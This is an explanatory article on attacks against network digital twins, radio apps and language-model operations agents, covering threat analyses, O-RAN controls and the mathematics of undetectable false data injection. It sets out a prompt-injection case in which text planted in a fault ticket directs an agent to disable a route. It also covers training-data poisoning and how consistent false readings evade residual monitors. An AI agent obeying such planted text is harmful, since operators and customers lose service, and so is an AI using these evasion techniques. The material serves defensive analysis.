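# Threats to network digital twins and AI agents: how attackers could manipulate the models that drive network decisions

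## What network twins and AI agents do, and how their decisions reach the network

A network digital twin is a software model of a real communications network, such as a mobile operator's radio sites or the fibre between a cloud company's data centres. Data from the network keeps the model current, and engineers use the twin to predict, test or choose changes. Telecom and cloud operators also run machine-learning apps and, more recently, agents built on large language models. These systems help decide how traffic travels, which radio cells stay switched on and how faults are repaired.

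Engineers used to make nearly all such choices by watching dashboards and typing commands into devices, and they still make many of them. The pressure to automate comes from the scale of networks. Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks*, consider manual management impractical for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Such software relies entirely on the data it receives about the network, and it acts through the same controls as the engineers. An attacker who corrupts the data, or the model that interprets it, could cause the network to damage its own service without taking over a router.

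### One decision, followed around the loop

Suppose two fibre routes join a pair of cities, a short northern one and a longer southern one. The northern route fills up on weekday evenings, when people stream video at home. The routers at each end count the traffic on every link and report the counts. These measurements are a form of telemetry, the data a network or computer system reports about itself, which also includes logs and traces. A data store holds the counts, along with a map of the network and a record of each device's settings.

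A model then uses the stored data to predict, for example, that the northern route will be 95% full by eight o'clock. An app or an agent compares the options and picks one, such as moving a third of the traffic south. It sends the choice to a controller, software that takes a view of the whole network as input and configures the network's devices. The controller writes new forwarding rules into the routers, and traffic shifts. The counters change, new telemetry comes back, and the loop begins again.

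This loop usually corrects its mistakes. If the forecast was too high, the next counts show that the northern route is half empty, and the controller moves some traffic back to it. But the correction relies on the same telemetry as the original reading. If a router on the northern route reports less traffic than it carries, the controller may send it more, and the next report can look as normal as the last. Customers might notice the congestion before the software detects it.

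A more formal version of the loop comes from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the body that writes the internet's technical standards. *Network Digital Twin (NDT)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), last updated in July 2026, sets out a reference architecture. It has the consensus of an IRTF research group but is not a standard. Its authors work for three operators (China Mobile, Telefónica and Orange) and one equipment vendor, Huawei.

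One of their examples puts one loop inside another. The outer loop starts from an "intent", a statement of the service the operator wants, such as keeping every link below 80% of capacity. It compares that goal with the service it observes and looks for a remedy when the two differ. The inner loop tries remedies on the twin until one works well enough. The outer loop applies the remedy to real devices only after that. With the two fibre routes, the inner loop might test moving a quarter, a third and half of the traffic, and reject the last because it would overload a smaller link further south.

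### How a twin differs from an ordinary simulation

Engineers have simulated networks for decades. A researcher gives a simulator such as ns-3 a topology and a traffic pattern, runs it and reads off the delays. The simulation and the real network do not affect each other. Zhou and colleagues treat simulators as predecessors of the twin and say the main difference is "interactive virtual-real mapping", a working connection between the model and the network it represents. The twin receives updates on performance, maintenance and health throughout the network's life. It can also send control data back to the network, and this loop can be fully automatic.

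In their architecture, the twin contains a data repository, a set of models and a management component that starts, stops and supervises them. The repository holds configuration, topology, operating state and measurements, live and historical, and is meant to serve as a "single source of 'truth'" for everything built on top. Basic models describe the devices and how they connect. Functional models use that description to diagnose faults, analyse traffic or predict what will happen next. A false entry in the repository therefore affects every model that draws on it.

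How closely a twin resembles its network depends a good deal on the network's size. For a small network, an operator can run virtual copies of the actual devices, which behave much like the originals but use a lot of computing power. Zhou and colleagues consider this too demanding for larger networks and suggest mathematical abstraction or machine learning instead. One example is a "bottleneck structure", a graph of the dependencies between traffic flows and the links that limit them. An operator can use it to calculate, without simulating any packets, how a change such as a new flow or a drop in a radio link's capacity would spread through the network. RouteNet, another of their examples, is a neural network that learns to estimate performance from the network's layout and traffic. Both methods save computation by leaving out some of the network's behaviour, which they therefore can't predict.

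In practice, network twins are less distinct from simulations than the definition implies. Zhou and colleagues allow a twin to run in isolation, with no live telemetry, while engineers assess a configuration change. They also describe research on network twins as in its infancy and note that current applications mostly use the twin as a simulation tool for one particular problem. The industry has no agreed definition either, so readers can learn little from the word "twin" in a product announcement about how much live data the product takes in or whether it sends anything out automatically.

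For security, those two things matter more than the label. An engineer who loads a simulator by hand chooses its inputs and can inspect them. A live twin continuously takes in data from thousands of devices, and its output may change the network before anyone checks it. The architecture document acknowledges that synchronisation enlarges the area open to attack, although it stresses the risk of leaked information rather than false information.

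### Forecasting, training and checking changes

Forecasting is the most familiar use of a twin. The twin combines current telemetry with past behaviour to estimate future load or to identify equipment that is likely to fail, so that a technician can replace it first. The eight o'clock estimate in the fibre example is one such forecast. A bad forecast does harm for as long as the operator acts on it, but measurements that haven't been tampered with will eventually show that it was wrong.

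Twins also serve as training environments for other models. Many machine-learning methods learn by trial and error, but operators can't allow much error on a live network because the usual target of 99.999% availability permits only about five minutes of outage a year. A twin lets the model make its mistakes on a copy. In one early example that Zhou and colleagues list, from 2019, researchers used the twin of a 5G edge-computing network to train an algorithm that allocated resources and saved energy, then installed the trained algorithm in the network. This approach also helps protect privacy, since the training data comes from the twin rather than from customers. But a flaw in the twin can pass into the trained model and stay there after someone has repaired the twin, which makes it harder to trace than a bad forecast.

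Operators also use twins to rehearse changes. An engineer or a program proposes an action, the twin estimates its effects, and the operator goes ahead only if the estimate looks acceptable. The inner loop described above works this way, and so does a software release that has to pass tests on the twin before it reaches production. Zhou and colleagues want future research to develop the same idea for AI agents, with the twin as a "sandbox" that verifies an agent's actions and limits the damage from hallucinations (confident output that has no basis in fact). A twin used this way can pass a harmful change or block a necessary one. Blocking a change could do just as much harm if that change was the repair for an outage.

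(Operators can also train staff on a twin, or bombard it with malformed data to find software bugs. Neither feeds directly into decisions about the live network.)

### Controllers, radio apps and operations agents

A twin usually advises, and a separate decision-maker picks the action. Three kinds of decision-maker matter here, and they differ in what they read, what they can change and how fast they act.

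The oldest of these systems is the controller of a wide-area network, the long-distance part that joins cities or data centres. In a traditional network, each router works out its own paths by exchanging messages with its neighbours. Software-defined networking moves this choice to a central controller. Ameur and colleagues describe the controller as maintaining a view of the whole topology and using it to compute paths and balance load. It typically recomputes paths every few minutes, and sooner when a link fails. Because it sees the whole network, the controller can use capacity better than routers acting separately, but an error in its view can misdirect traffic everywhere.

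Radio networks work on shorter timescales. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the operator. Open RAN is a way of building it from interchangeable parts with open interfaces, following the specifications of an industry group called the O-RAN Alliance. Its controller, the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), comes in two versions, both of which host apps, often from third parties. The near-real-time RIC runs xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second and can, for example, hand a phone over from a crowded cell to a quieter one. The non-real-time RIC runs rApps, which work over periods longer than a second and set policy. An rApp might decide which cells to switch off at night to save electricity.

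An xApp or an rApp generally does one job, and its inputs are mostly numbers such as signal strength and load. Operations agents, which are programs built on large language models, have a broader role. They read telemetry, diagnose faults and propose or carry out repairs. In their survey, Ameur and colleagues split this work into detecting or predicting an anomaly, finding its root cause and resolving it. Statistical models that track measurements over time typically handle detection. Resolving an anomaly requires planning, because a repair may take several actions in the right order. Ameur and colleagues attribute the recent interest in language-model agents to this need for planning.

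Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent is a working example, though the public descriptions come from the company and its supplier. It runs on Google's Gemini models and went live in November 2025, according to Geelen (2026) in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. In the launch announcement, Geelen described several agents working in sequence. One searches public directories and social media for upcoming events in Germany and estimates their size and location. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected crowd, watches the network during the event and recommends measures. A further agent carries out these measures, such as reallocating resources or changing configuration, and records the outcome. Such work takes a few minutes, down from about an hour, according to the launch announcement, or around one minute, down from hours, according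 to the 2026 announcement. By either figure, the agent is far slower than an xApp but much faster than a team of people.

The RAN Guardian's first step also shows that an agent's inputs can come from well outside the network, including social media, where anyone can post about an event. The company says the agent automatically verifies what it gathers but does not explain how.

These decision-makers can also be layered, with one sending requests to another. Ameur and colleagues point out that wide-area controllers have programming interfaces through which an agent can request a route or trigger a reconfiguration. An agent can also submit a description of the desired state to a cloud platform such as Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, and the platform makes the changes needed to reach that state. An agent can therefore affect a router or server without direct access to it,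 provided the agent has permission to send requests to the controller. The controller will ordinarily carry out a valid request from an authorised program.

### Integrity and the places where it can fail

In security engineering, integrity means that nobody has altered data, models or commands without the right to do so. For the twin, Zhou and colleagues also ask that the data going in and out be accurate. One safeguard they suggest is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone modifies the data. A hash can show that a reading arrived as the router sent it. But if the router measured wrongly, or an attacker controls the router, the hash will match even though the reading is false.

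Integrity can fail in the loop's inputs, model or instructions, and the two fibre routes can illustrate all three.

Attackers can manipulate decisions by falsifying the model's inputs. For example, an attacker who has taken over a router could make it report the northern route as 40% full when it is 90% full. The model works as designed, but the app sends more traffic north because that is the right decision given the figures it has.

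The model itself can be the problem even when all the current readings are accurate. Suppose an attacker adds falsified records of past evenings to the forecasting model's training data, so that it learns to predict a drop in traffic on the northern route after seven o'clock. The model will then repeatedly underestimate the evening load. Checking tonight's telemetry for tampering won't reveal the attack, because only the training data was falsified.

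Instructions are the goals, policies and commands that direct the system. Someone without authority could change the operator's stated goal so that the controller keeps the southern route empty. With an operations agent, the attacker may not need access to the goal. The agent reads fault tickets, and an outsider who can write in one could add a line telling the agent to take the southern route out of service. The ticket is supposed to be an input, but a language model receives both instructions and inputs as text and can confuse the two. A conventional controller reads a link's load as a number and cannot mistake it for a command in this way.

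### How much authority operators have handed over by late 2026

The industry measures network autonomy with a scale from TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers. At Level 0, people run the network by hand. At Level 1, software performs repetitive tasks that people set up in advance, and at Level 2, it monitors and adjusts particular parts of the network on its own under certain conditions. A Level 3 network adjusts itself to changing conditions within some domains, such as the radio network. A Level 4 network does this across domains and also makes decisions based on predictions. A Level 5 network is fully autonomous in every domain.

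In August, Le Maistre (2026) reported in *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* that the Spanish operator, like many others, was still working towards Level 4 autonomy. The NGMN Alliance, a group formed by mobile operators, has published a framework for choosing the components of agent-based automation, which Telecompaper's *NGMN outlines agentic AI roadmap towards Level 4 autonomy in mobile networks* presents as a path to that level. In November, Pearce (2026) described agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, and presented making and executing decisions without people as a longer-term ambition.

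That picture of the industry seems about right, but some operators already let agents act. Deutsche Telekom counted more than 100 repair actions that its RAN Guardian agent triggered autonomously at Christmas markets in its first month. The company reports that during the 2026 Carnival season, the agent identified around 130 large events served by 611 mobile sites and adjusted the five sites that reached peak load. The agent has real authority over a live network, but it used that authority on less than 1% of the sites involved.

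Deutsche Telekom's confidence comes partly from limits on what its agents can choose. At an industry forum covered in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025), its network strategy chief Ahmed Hafez said the company lets agents decide most actions, while a human team reviews what they do and staff can stop the AI at any point. He said risk falls further if an agent can choose only from a finite list of safe actions. This restriction is sensible, but an attacker might exploit the fact that a generally safe action can do harm at the wrong moment. For example, shifting capacity towards a concert is routine, but it does harm if the concert doesn't exist and the capacity was needed elsewhere.

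Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reported in October that the company was moving towards increasingly autonomous networks while retaining human approval for critical changes. That approval will matter more as agents cover more of the network. MINDR, a successor to the RAN Guardian that the company planned to put into production later in 2026, covers the radio, transport and core networks together. Human approval also suits agents better than radio apps. A person can review a plan that an agent took a minute to prepare, but an xApp has only a fraction of a second for each decision, which is too short for human approval, so any limits on it have to be in place before it runs.

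The Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison (IOH) uses a twin for part of the work that Deutsche Telekom gives to a person. *Trusted Autonomous Intervention* (Baldock, 2026), a contributed article that promotes the work of IOH and its supplier Huawei, describes a twin that mirrors the live network. The article says every high-risk action, whether prompted by a fault or an agent's decision, "should first be simulated" to check its purpose, its impact and whether it can be undone. The companies state that the system as a whole is in live service across more than 55,000 sites and resolves 80% of cases in a single automatic step.

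The article says the companies' "intent" is that only actions that pass the simulation may enter the production network, but the next sentence describes the blocking of dangerous actions as though it already happens every time. It is safer to read the gate as an intention, and to treat the companies' claim of a "1:1" mirror with the same caution. According to Zhou and colleagues, copying a network device by device becomes too expensive at large scale, so a twin of 55,000 sites presumably relies on simplified models for much of what it predicts. An action that passes the simulation would then have been tested only against those simplified models.

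## What threat analyses identify as open to attack

In a threat analysis, security engineers take a system's design, mark each point where data passes from one party's control to another's, and ask what an attacker could do there. They need no laboratory and can do this before the system is built. Researchers at the equipment maker Ericsson published a threat analysis for network twins in 2023, and the O-RAN Alliance maintains a much larger one for Open RAN.

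### Tampering with a twin

Many threat analyses use STRIDE, a method that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed in 1999. The name stands for six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: pretending to be another person or device.
- Tampering: altering data or code.
- Repudiation: denying an action that one took.
- Information disclosure: exposing data to people who have no right to it.
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable, for example by using up its resources.
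- Elevation of privilege: gaining rights that nobody granted.

According to *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022), each kind of threat violates a different security property, and tampering violates integrity.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the procedure for a threat analysis. An analyst divides the system into processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, and marks the boundaries where trust changes. The analyst then lists the threats to each element, rates their impact and likelihood, and plans countermeasures. Going element by element is more systematic than brainstorming.

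In the example of the two fibre routes, besides tampering with the traffic counts and training records, an attacker could edit the network map in the data store to make a small link on the southern route appear larger than it is. The twin would then approve a shift of traffic that overloads the link. The attacker could also alter the forecasting model's code, or change the approved command on its way back to the network without tampering with the twin itself.

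Most of these targets exist without a twin, since any managed network collects counts and sends commands. In *Network Digital Twins* (2023), the Ericsson researchers used STRIDE to identify the threats that a twin adds. They found three sources of new threats in the design of twins: the detailed system data that operators export to the twin, the new communication channels, and the synchronisation process. They analysed designs rather than running an experiment, but their reasoning holds for any twin that takes in live data.

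Synchronisation matters because a twin's prediction is useful only if the twin matches the network at that moment. If an attacker delays the routers' reports by 20 minutes while evening traffic is climbing, the data is genuine, but the twin tests its remedy against less traffic than the network is now carrying. STRIDE would probably class the delay as denial of service because it makes fresh data unavailable, though its effect on the decision is much the same as that of a false reading.

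The exported data creates a less direct risk. A thief who copies the twin's data store gets the network map, device settings and traffic history in one place. A thief who also had the models could privately test false readings until one produced the desired decision. Zhou and colleagues stress the risk of a leak, and such a leak could make later tampering much easier.

STRIDE can also miss outsiders who mislead a twin without altering any data. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) explains that STRIDE relies on a table matching types of element to types of threat. The usual version applies tampering to processes, stores and flows but not to outside parties. If a large group of customers generated real but unusual traffic every evening for a month, the forecasting model would learn a false pattern from accurate measurements.

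Analysing elements one at a time can also miss threats that arise only when components interact, a weakness that *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* reports from a STRIDE analysis of a power-grid testbed. This matters for a control loop because a false count does harm only after a sound forecast uses it and a valid command applies the result to the routers.

### Attackers by the access they need

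This section groups threats by the attacker's position, from least access to most. Threat catalogues usually group them by component, but grouping by position makes it easier to see which decisions each attacker could influence.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can alter | Decisions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user whose traffic or messages the operator logs | Text in logs and fault tickets; the pattern of the user's own traffic | An operations agent's diagnosis and repair; a traffic forecast, if many users act together |
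| Compromised phone or cell | A phone's own signal reports; a cell's load and performance figures | An xApp's choice of cell for a phone; an rApp's choice of cells to switch off |
| Malicious or compromised app | Shared measurements that other apps read, if it may write them; its own commands | Decisions by other apps on the same RIC; the settings of base stations it may control |
| Supplier | An app's code, a trained model or its training data, before delivery | Any decision the product makes, at every operator that installs it |
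| Insider with write access to the data store | Current and past telemetry, the network map, records of device settings | Forecasts, tests of changes on the twin, and models that later train on the stored data |

The damage an attacker can do does not always grow with the attacker's access. The outside user has the least access but can still plant a sentence in a log. This has no effect on an xApp that reads only numbers, but an operations agent reads text and may have permission to reconfigure large parts of the network. Planting text so that a language model follows it as an instruction is called prompt injection. If it succeeds, the attacker's reach depends on the agent's permissions, so the attacker doesn't need any of their own.

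The O-RAN Alliance's catalogue was slow to cover prompt injection. In its annual security update, the O-RAN Alliance (2025) said that its security group had added 39 threats against AI and machine learning to the catalogue during 2024 and analysed them with STRIDE. The group drew ten kinds of attack from two general lists of machine-learning risks, dated 2021 and 2023. These include manipulated inputs, data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns) and stolen models, but not prompt injection. The omission is understandable because the catalogue is about xApps and rApps, most of which process numbers, but it makes the catalogue a poor fit for operators that now let language-model agents carry out repairs.

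A compromised cell gives an attacker much more influence than a compromised phone. One phone's false signal report may send that phone to the wrong cell, but it has little effect on an average over hundreds of phones. A cell's load figure covers everyone it serves, so if a busy cell reports that it is nearly empty, an rApp designed to save electricity may switch it off.

Suppliers are unusual because they can act before the operator has anything to monitor. Open RAN's interchangeable parts increase the number of suppliers but also help with defence. Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, point out that an operator can isolate or patch one component without overhauling the whole system, and can install its own security apps instead of waiting for a single vendor. Whether interchangeable parts favour the attacker or the operator probably depends on how carefully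 the operator vets what it installs.

The alliance's update reports that successful attacks on telecom companies by insiders working for nation states rose during 2024, but it names no cases. Since 2020, the security group has assumed that an attacker is always present inside the network, an approach known as zero trust. For a twin, the most troubling attacker in the table is the insider who can write to the data store, because all the twin's models use data from that store.

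### What the O-RAN Alliance requires of apps

The alliance's security group also writes the rules that products must follow, and the European standards body ETSI republishes them. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) sets out how an xApp is admitted to a network. The company that makes the app and the operator or cloud provider that will run it both sign the software package. When the cloud platform starts the app, it verifies both signatures and checks that nobody has changed the package since it was signed.

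The app must then register. It generates a cryptographic key pair and sends a request to the RIC, which confirms that the app holds the private key and assigns the app a unique identifier. The operator's certificate authority issues a certificate containing the identifier. After that, the app and the RIC use certificates to prove their identities to each other whenever they connect.

Access roles limit what a registered app can do. The RIC grants permissions through OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorisation system, and the guideline is to give each app only the permissions it needs. An operator can restrict an app to particular base stations, and only authorised apps may send them control requests. Apps also need authorisation to store and fetch data in the RIC's shared database.

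These controls should stop an unknown program from joining, an attacker from altering a software package in transit, and an app from commanding equipment outside its role. They protect much less against an authorised app. A signature identifies who approved the software and shows that it hasn't changed, but a supplier can sign an app that contains a hidden fault. If an app's role includes writing measurements to the shared database, any false measurements it writes will have a valid certificate and the right permission.

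ETSI's specification requires the RIC to verify that data from base stations has valid values and doesn't arrive too fast, and to log a security event if a check fails. Its example of a valid value is one within a predefined range. This check will catch malformed data, but a competent attacker could pass it by sending plausible false values, such as reporting 20 phones for a cell that serves 200.

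Protection is weaker on the open fronthaul, the link between a radio unit and the equipment that processes its signals. MACsec, a standard that encrypts network links and protects their integrity, was still optional there in February 2026, according to the O-RAN Alliance (2026). The basic control identifies the device that plugs into a network port but, according to the alliance's 2025 update, does not establish that the data crossing the link is authentic. Customers' traffic is encrypted separately under mobile standards, so mainly control and timing messages are exposed.

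The alliance's 2026 update also lists mandatory requirements for AI, including model integrity, the prevention of data poisoning, and adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately misleading examples. These requirements are harder to audit than a package's signature, which a tester can check in seconds, because confirming that nobody has poisoned a model is still a research problem.

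According to the O-RAN Alliance's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), its specifications as a whole had by March 2026 reached "Initial", the second of four levels on a US government scale for zero trust. The alliance also considers contextual information beyond identity outside their scope, so an operator that wants to withdraw access from an app that starts behaving oddly will probably need its own rules.

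Products may also lack features that specifications say they should support. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of the servers that handle policies sent from the slower RIC to the faster one. The servers often lacked support for encrypted connections and OAuth, so attackers could intercept or alter the policies. Some of the server software came from the O-RAN Software Community, which produces reference implementations of the alliance's designs.

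### Which threats researchers have demonstrated

Villa and colleagues built their database to compare the threats the alliance lists with the attacks and defences researchers have tested. It links the alliance's 2025 threat model to network components, software, known vulnerabilities and 35 papers that report experiments. The table shows part of the result. Its last column counts attack and defence papers together, and a paper can appear in more than one row.

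| Component | What it does | Listed threats | Papers with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-real-time RIC | Runs xApps | 77 | 25 |
| Non-real-time RIC | Runs rApps | 75 | 1 |
| O-Cloud | Hosts the other software components | 72 | 0 |
| Service Management and Orchestration (SMO) | Configures and monitors the radio network | 48 | 0 |
| Distributed unit (O-DU) | Processes radio signals in real time | 47 | 1 |
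| Radio unit (O-RU) | Sends and receives the radio signals | 43 | 1 |
| Open fronthaul | Connects the radio unit to the distributed unit | 22 | 4 |
| E2 interface | Connects the near-real-time RIC to base-station equipment | 2 | 6 |

Most research has focused on the near-real-time RIC. Of the 32 attacks in the database, which come from 18 papers, 25 target this RIC or its xApps, and three of the other seven concern the fronthaul. The demonstrated attacks include malicious xApps that corrupt the measurements used by machine-learning models, which is the third position in the table of attackers. Suppliers and insiders appear less often in this research, although both could do more damage.

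Villa and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience. Anyone can download an open-source RIC and build a testbed around it, but a realistic SMO or O-Cloud requires equipment and software that fit a vendor's system. They also think academics prefer the novel "AI-driven" parts of Open RAN to the management layers beneath them.

This gap matters for twins. The alliance's list of architecture elements does not include a twin, so an operator would have to attach one to the existing components. A twin of a radio network would presumably get much of its data from the SMO, which collects performance and fault reports, and might well run on the O-Cloud. The database lists 120 threats against those two components, counting shared threats twice, but no experiments on either.

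The zeros mean only that Villa and colleagues found no experiments in their curated set of papers, and someone may have published one elsewhere. They used a language model to extract attacks and defences from the papers, then checked the results by hand. Of the 125 items extracted, two had no support in the papers and one was unrelated to Open RAN, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

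The threat counts are a weaker guide. One threat can apply to several components, and the counts for the database's nine components add up to 477, although the alliance put the number of distinct threats at over 160. A high count may show only that a component appears in many entries. The catalogue also has gaps. It lists no threats against the F1 interface, which connects two parts of a base station, yet one of the 35 papers tested that interface.

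Villa and colleagues recommend that academics move away from "redundant" attacks on machine-learning models and test the distributed unit and the internal interfaces instead. More tests there would help, but the number of listed threats alone does not show that an attack on the distributed unit would be more likely or more harmful than another attack on an xApp.

The software flaws researchers have found so far also reveal little about false data. Villa and colleagues counted 21 weaknesses behind known vulnerabilities in Open RAN software. Nineteen were memory errors, exhausted resources or failed internal checks, which mostly crash or slow a program. Fuzzing, which means feeding software malformed input until something breaks, uncovered 18 of the 20 vulnerabilities they credited to research papers. But it will rarely reveal that a controller accepts a plausible false measurement, because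 nothing breaks when that happens.

### Ratings without measurements

The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to cause harm, and an attack as the realisation of a threat. It rates each threat's severity and likelihood, then combines the two into a level of risk. The ninth version, which the alliance announced in July 2026, also records the risk that remains once the security requirements are in place. This is an improvement because operators need to know what their existing controls leave uncovered.

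The severity and likelihood ratings are still judgements about a design. They do not measure how many customers would lose service or how many attacks occur each year. The share of catalogue entries about a type of attack also does not measure how often it happens. *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces* cites a finding that 60% of the O-RAN risks identified as of 2024 related to denial of service and performance, but operators could suffer a very different mix of attacks.

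Threat analyses can rate only the threats that analysts think of. *Advanced Security Threat Modelling for Blockchain-Based FinTech Applications* (2023) summarises earlier research in which STRIDE raised fairly few false alarms but missed a moderately high share of real threats. An operator can therefore treat an entry in a STRIDE catalogue as a reason to investigate, but should not take a missing entry as evidence of safety. Learning whether a false measurement would be accepted and how much service would be lost requires mathematical analysis or a test on a system.

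## What theory says about false data that passes checks

Monitoring software often checks incoming data by comparing each measurement with the value a model predicts. Engineers call the difference the residual, and a large residual sets off an alarm. For simple models, mathematicians can work out which false measurements this check cannot detect. Most of this theory comes from research on power grids and industrial plants, whose operators, like network operators, run large systems from remote readings. Much of it also applies to network traffic counters.

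### Why consistent false readings leave no trace

A monitor cannot detect an attack if the false readings match what the network would report in some other normal state. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) builds a general theory on this observation. Suppose an attacker makes every counter on the northern fibre route report a quiet evening's traffic on a busy evening. Quiet evenings do occur, so the monitor cannot detect the attack from the readings alone.

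With a linear model, the condition becomes exact. An engineer wants to know n quantities, such as the traffic between each pair of cities, and has readings from m counters. If x is the list of true quantities and y the list of readings, then

y = Hx + e

where e stands for small, ordinary measurement errors. H is a table of numbers with a row for each counter and a column for each quantity, and it gives the reading each counter should show for any x. For traffic, an entry is 1 if the flow passes that counter and 0 if it does not.

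The monitor has y and H but not x, so it estimates x by least squares: it picks the x̂ that makes the squared differences between y and Hx̂ add up to as little as possible. If the readings are sufficient to determine x, the answer is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy

and the residual is r = y − Hx̂. The alarm sounds if the length of r (the square root of the sum of its squares) exceeds a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold so that ordinary errors rarely cross it.

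Now suppose an attacker picks any list of errors c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(y + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀHc = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂ = r.

The attack shifts the estimate by exactly c but leaves the residual unchanged, so lowering the monitor's threshold does not help detect it.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for power grids, where control centres had relied on the residual to catch bad meters. They also simulated the attack on standard test grids. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control only 10 meters in most cases to plant a chosen error in one estimated quantity. The other 1,112 meters would not expose the attack even if they all reported correctly, because their readings would be the same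 with or without it.

For traffic counters, c is an imaginary flow and Hc is the amount it would add to each counter along its path. An attacker who wants to hide 8 Gbps (gigabits per second) of real traffic subtracts 8 from each of those counters and leaves the others unchanged. This arithmetic arguably suits traffic better than electricity, because the load on a link is the sum of the flows that cross it, while the linear model of a power grid is an approximation.

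One difference that favours the attacker is that a network usually has more flows than counters. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used data from Abilene, a research backbone with 12 sites and 54 link measurements. Twelve sites can exchange 132 flows, so the link counts could not determine each flow even if every counter were accurate. Engineers can still check whether the counts agree with one another, but any false readings of the form Hc will pass that check.

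### Four counters on one path

In this example, a path runs from router A through router B to router C. Each of its two links has a counter at both ends, and all four counters read 10 Gbps. The only unknown is the traffic on the path, so H is a column of four ones and the least-squares estimate is the average of the readings. The table shows what happens as an attacker changes more of the readings to 2 Gbps, ignoring ordinary errors.

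| Counters falsified | Estimate (Gbps) | Residual of each counter | Length of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | 8 | −6, 2, 2, 2 | 6.9 |
| Two | 6 | −4, −4, 4, 4 | 8.0 |
| Three | 4 | −2, −2, −2, 6 | 6.9 |
| Four | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

When one counter is false, the check raises an alarm, and the monitor can identify the counter, discard it and recover the right answer. Two false counters produce the largest residual in the table, but the monitor cannot tell from the four readings which two are false. The path could carry 10, with two counters reading low, or 2, with two counters reading high.

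With three false counters, the residual is as long as it was with one, but the outlier is now the only true reading. Software that automatically discards the outlier would remove that reading and accept the false value, 2. When all four counters are false, no alarm sounds.

Suppose each link can carry 12 Gbps. A controller working from the false figure calculates that the path carries 2 and has 10 to spare, so it moves another 8 Gbps there and expects a comfortable total of 10. The real total is 18. The first link can carry only 12 of that and drops the other 6, a third of everything sent. (In practice many senders would slow down when their data went missing, so customers might notice slow service more than outright loss.)

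In the example, Router B holds two of the four counters, so an attacker who takes over that router alone can produce the tie. Counting counters can mislead because two that share a router, or the same faulty software, may together provide only one independent measurement.

### How many honest measurements a monitor needs

To detect the attack on the path, the operator needs at least one honest, independent measurement of the traffic. To identify which measurements are false, the operator needs an honest majority among the equivalent measurements. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a general version for monitors that use measurements from one moment at a time. Some attack on k measurements makes the false measurements impossible to identify exactly when some attack on at most 2k measurements is undetectable. On the four-counter path, the smallest undetectable attack involves all four counters,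 so an attack on two can leave a tie between the false and honest counters.

The factor of two comes from comparing two rival explanations. If each explanation requires at most k counters to be wrong, the readings they imply can differ at no more than 2k counters. The monitor can rule one out only if those readings differ at more than 2k counters.

Watching the system for longer does not remove the limit. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves that, for linear systems that change over time, no method can guarantee recovery of the true state once half the sensors are false. For almost all such systems, recovery is possible when fewer than half are false, so a system with four sensors can tolerate one false sensor and a system with five can tolerate two. Traffic networks are likely to be among the exceptions,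 because a typical counter measures only a few of the flows. If all the counters measuring a flow are false, accurate counters elsewhere do not help recover it, even if they are the majority.

An operator can protect certain measurements instead of relying on a majority. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements", which are just enough readings to determine every unknown, is both necessary and sufficient to defend against the attack of Liu and colleagues. If the attacker cannot change the protected readings, c must produce no change in them. Because those readings determine every unknown, c must then be zero. The four-counter path has one unknown, so one protected counter is enough. A large network needs as many protected readings as it has unknowns, which could be expensive.

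Some information can be recovered from partly falsified data even when the full state of the network cannot. Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues studied this problem in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025), partly because compromised routers can falsify traffic data. They proved that if up to q readings are false, the recoverable information is whatever the readings would still determine no matter which 2q of them were removed. In one of their examples, five readings cannot determine five unknowns even without an attack, but with one false reading, a majority vote still gives the average of the first three unknowns and the average of the last two. Similarly, an operator might be sure of the total traffic on a link but not of how much each city contributed. Halder and colleagues also proved that working out which information is recoverable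 is computationally intractable for arbitrary networks, though it is easy for some regular structures.

### Replay, slow drift, scaling and coordinated falsification

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) tested four patterns attackers can use to falsify readings over time. These patterns apply equally well to traffic counters.

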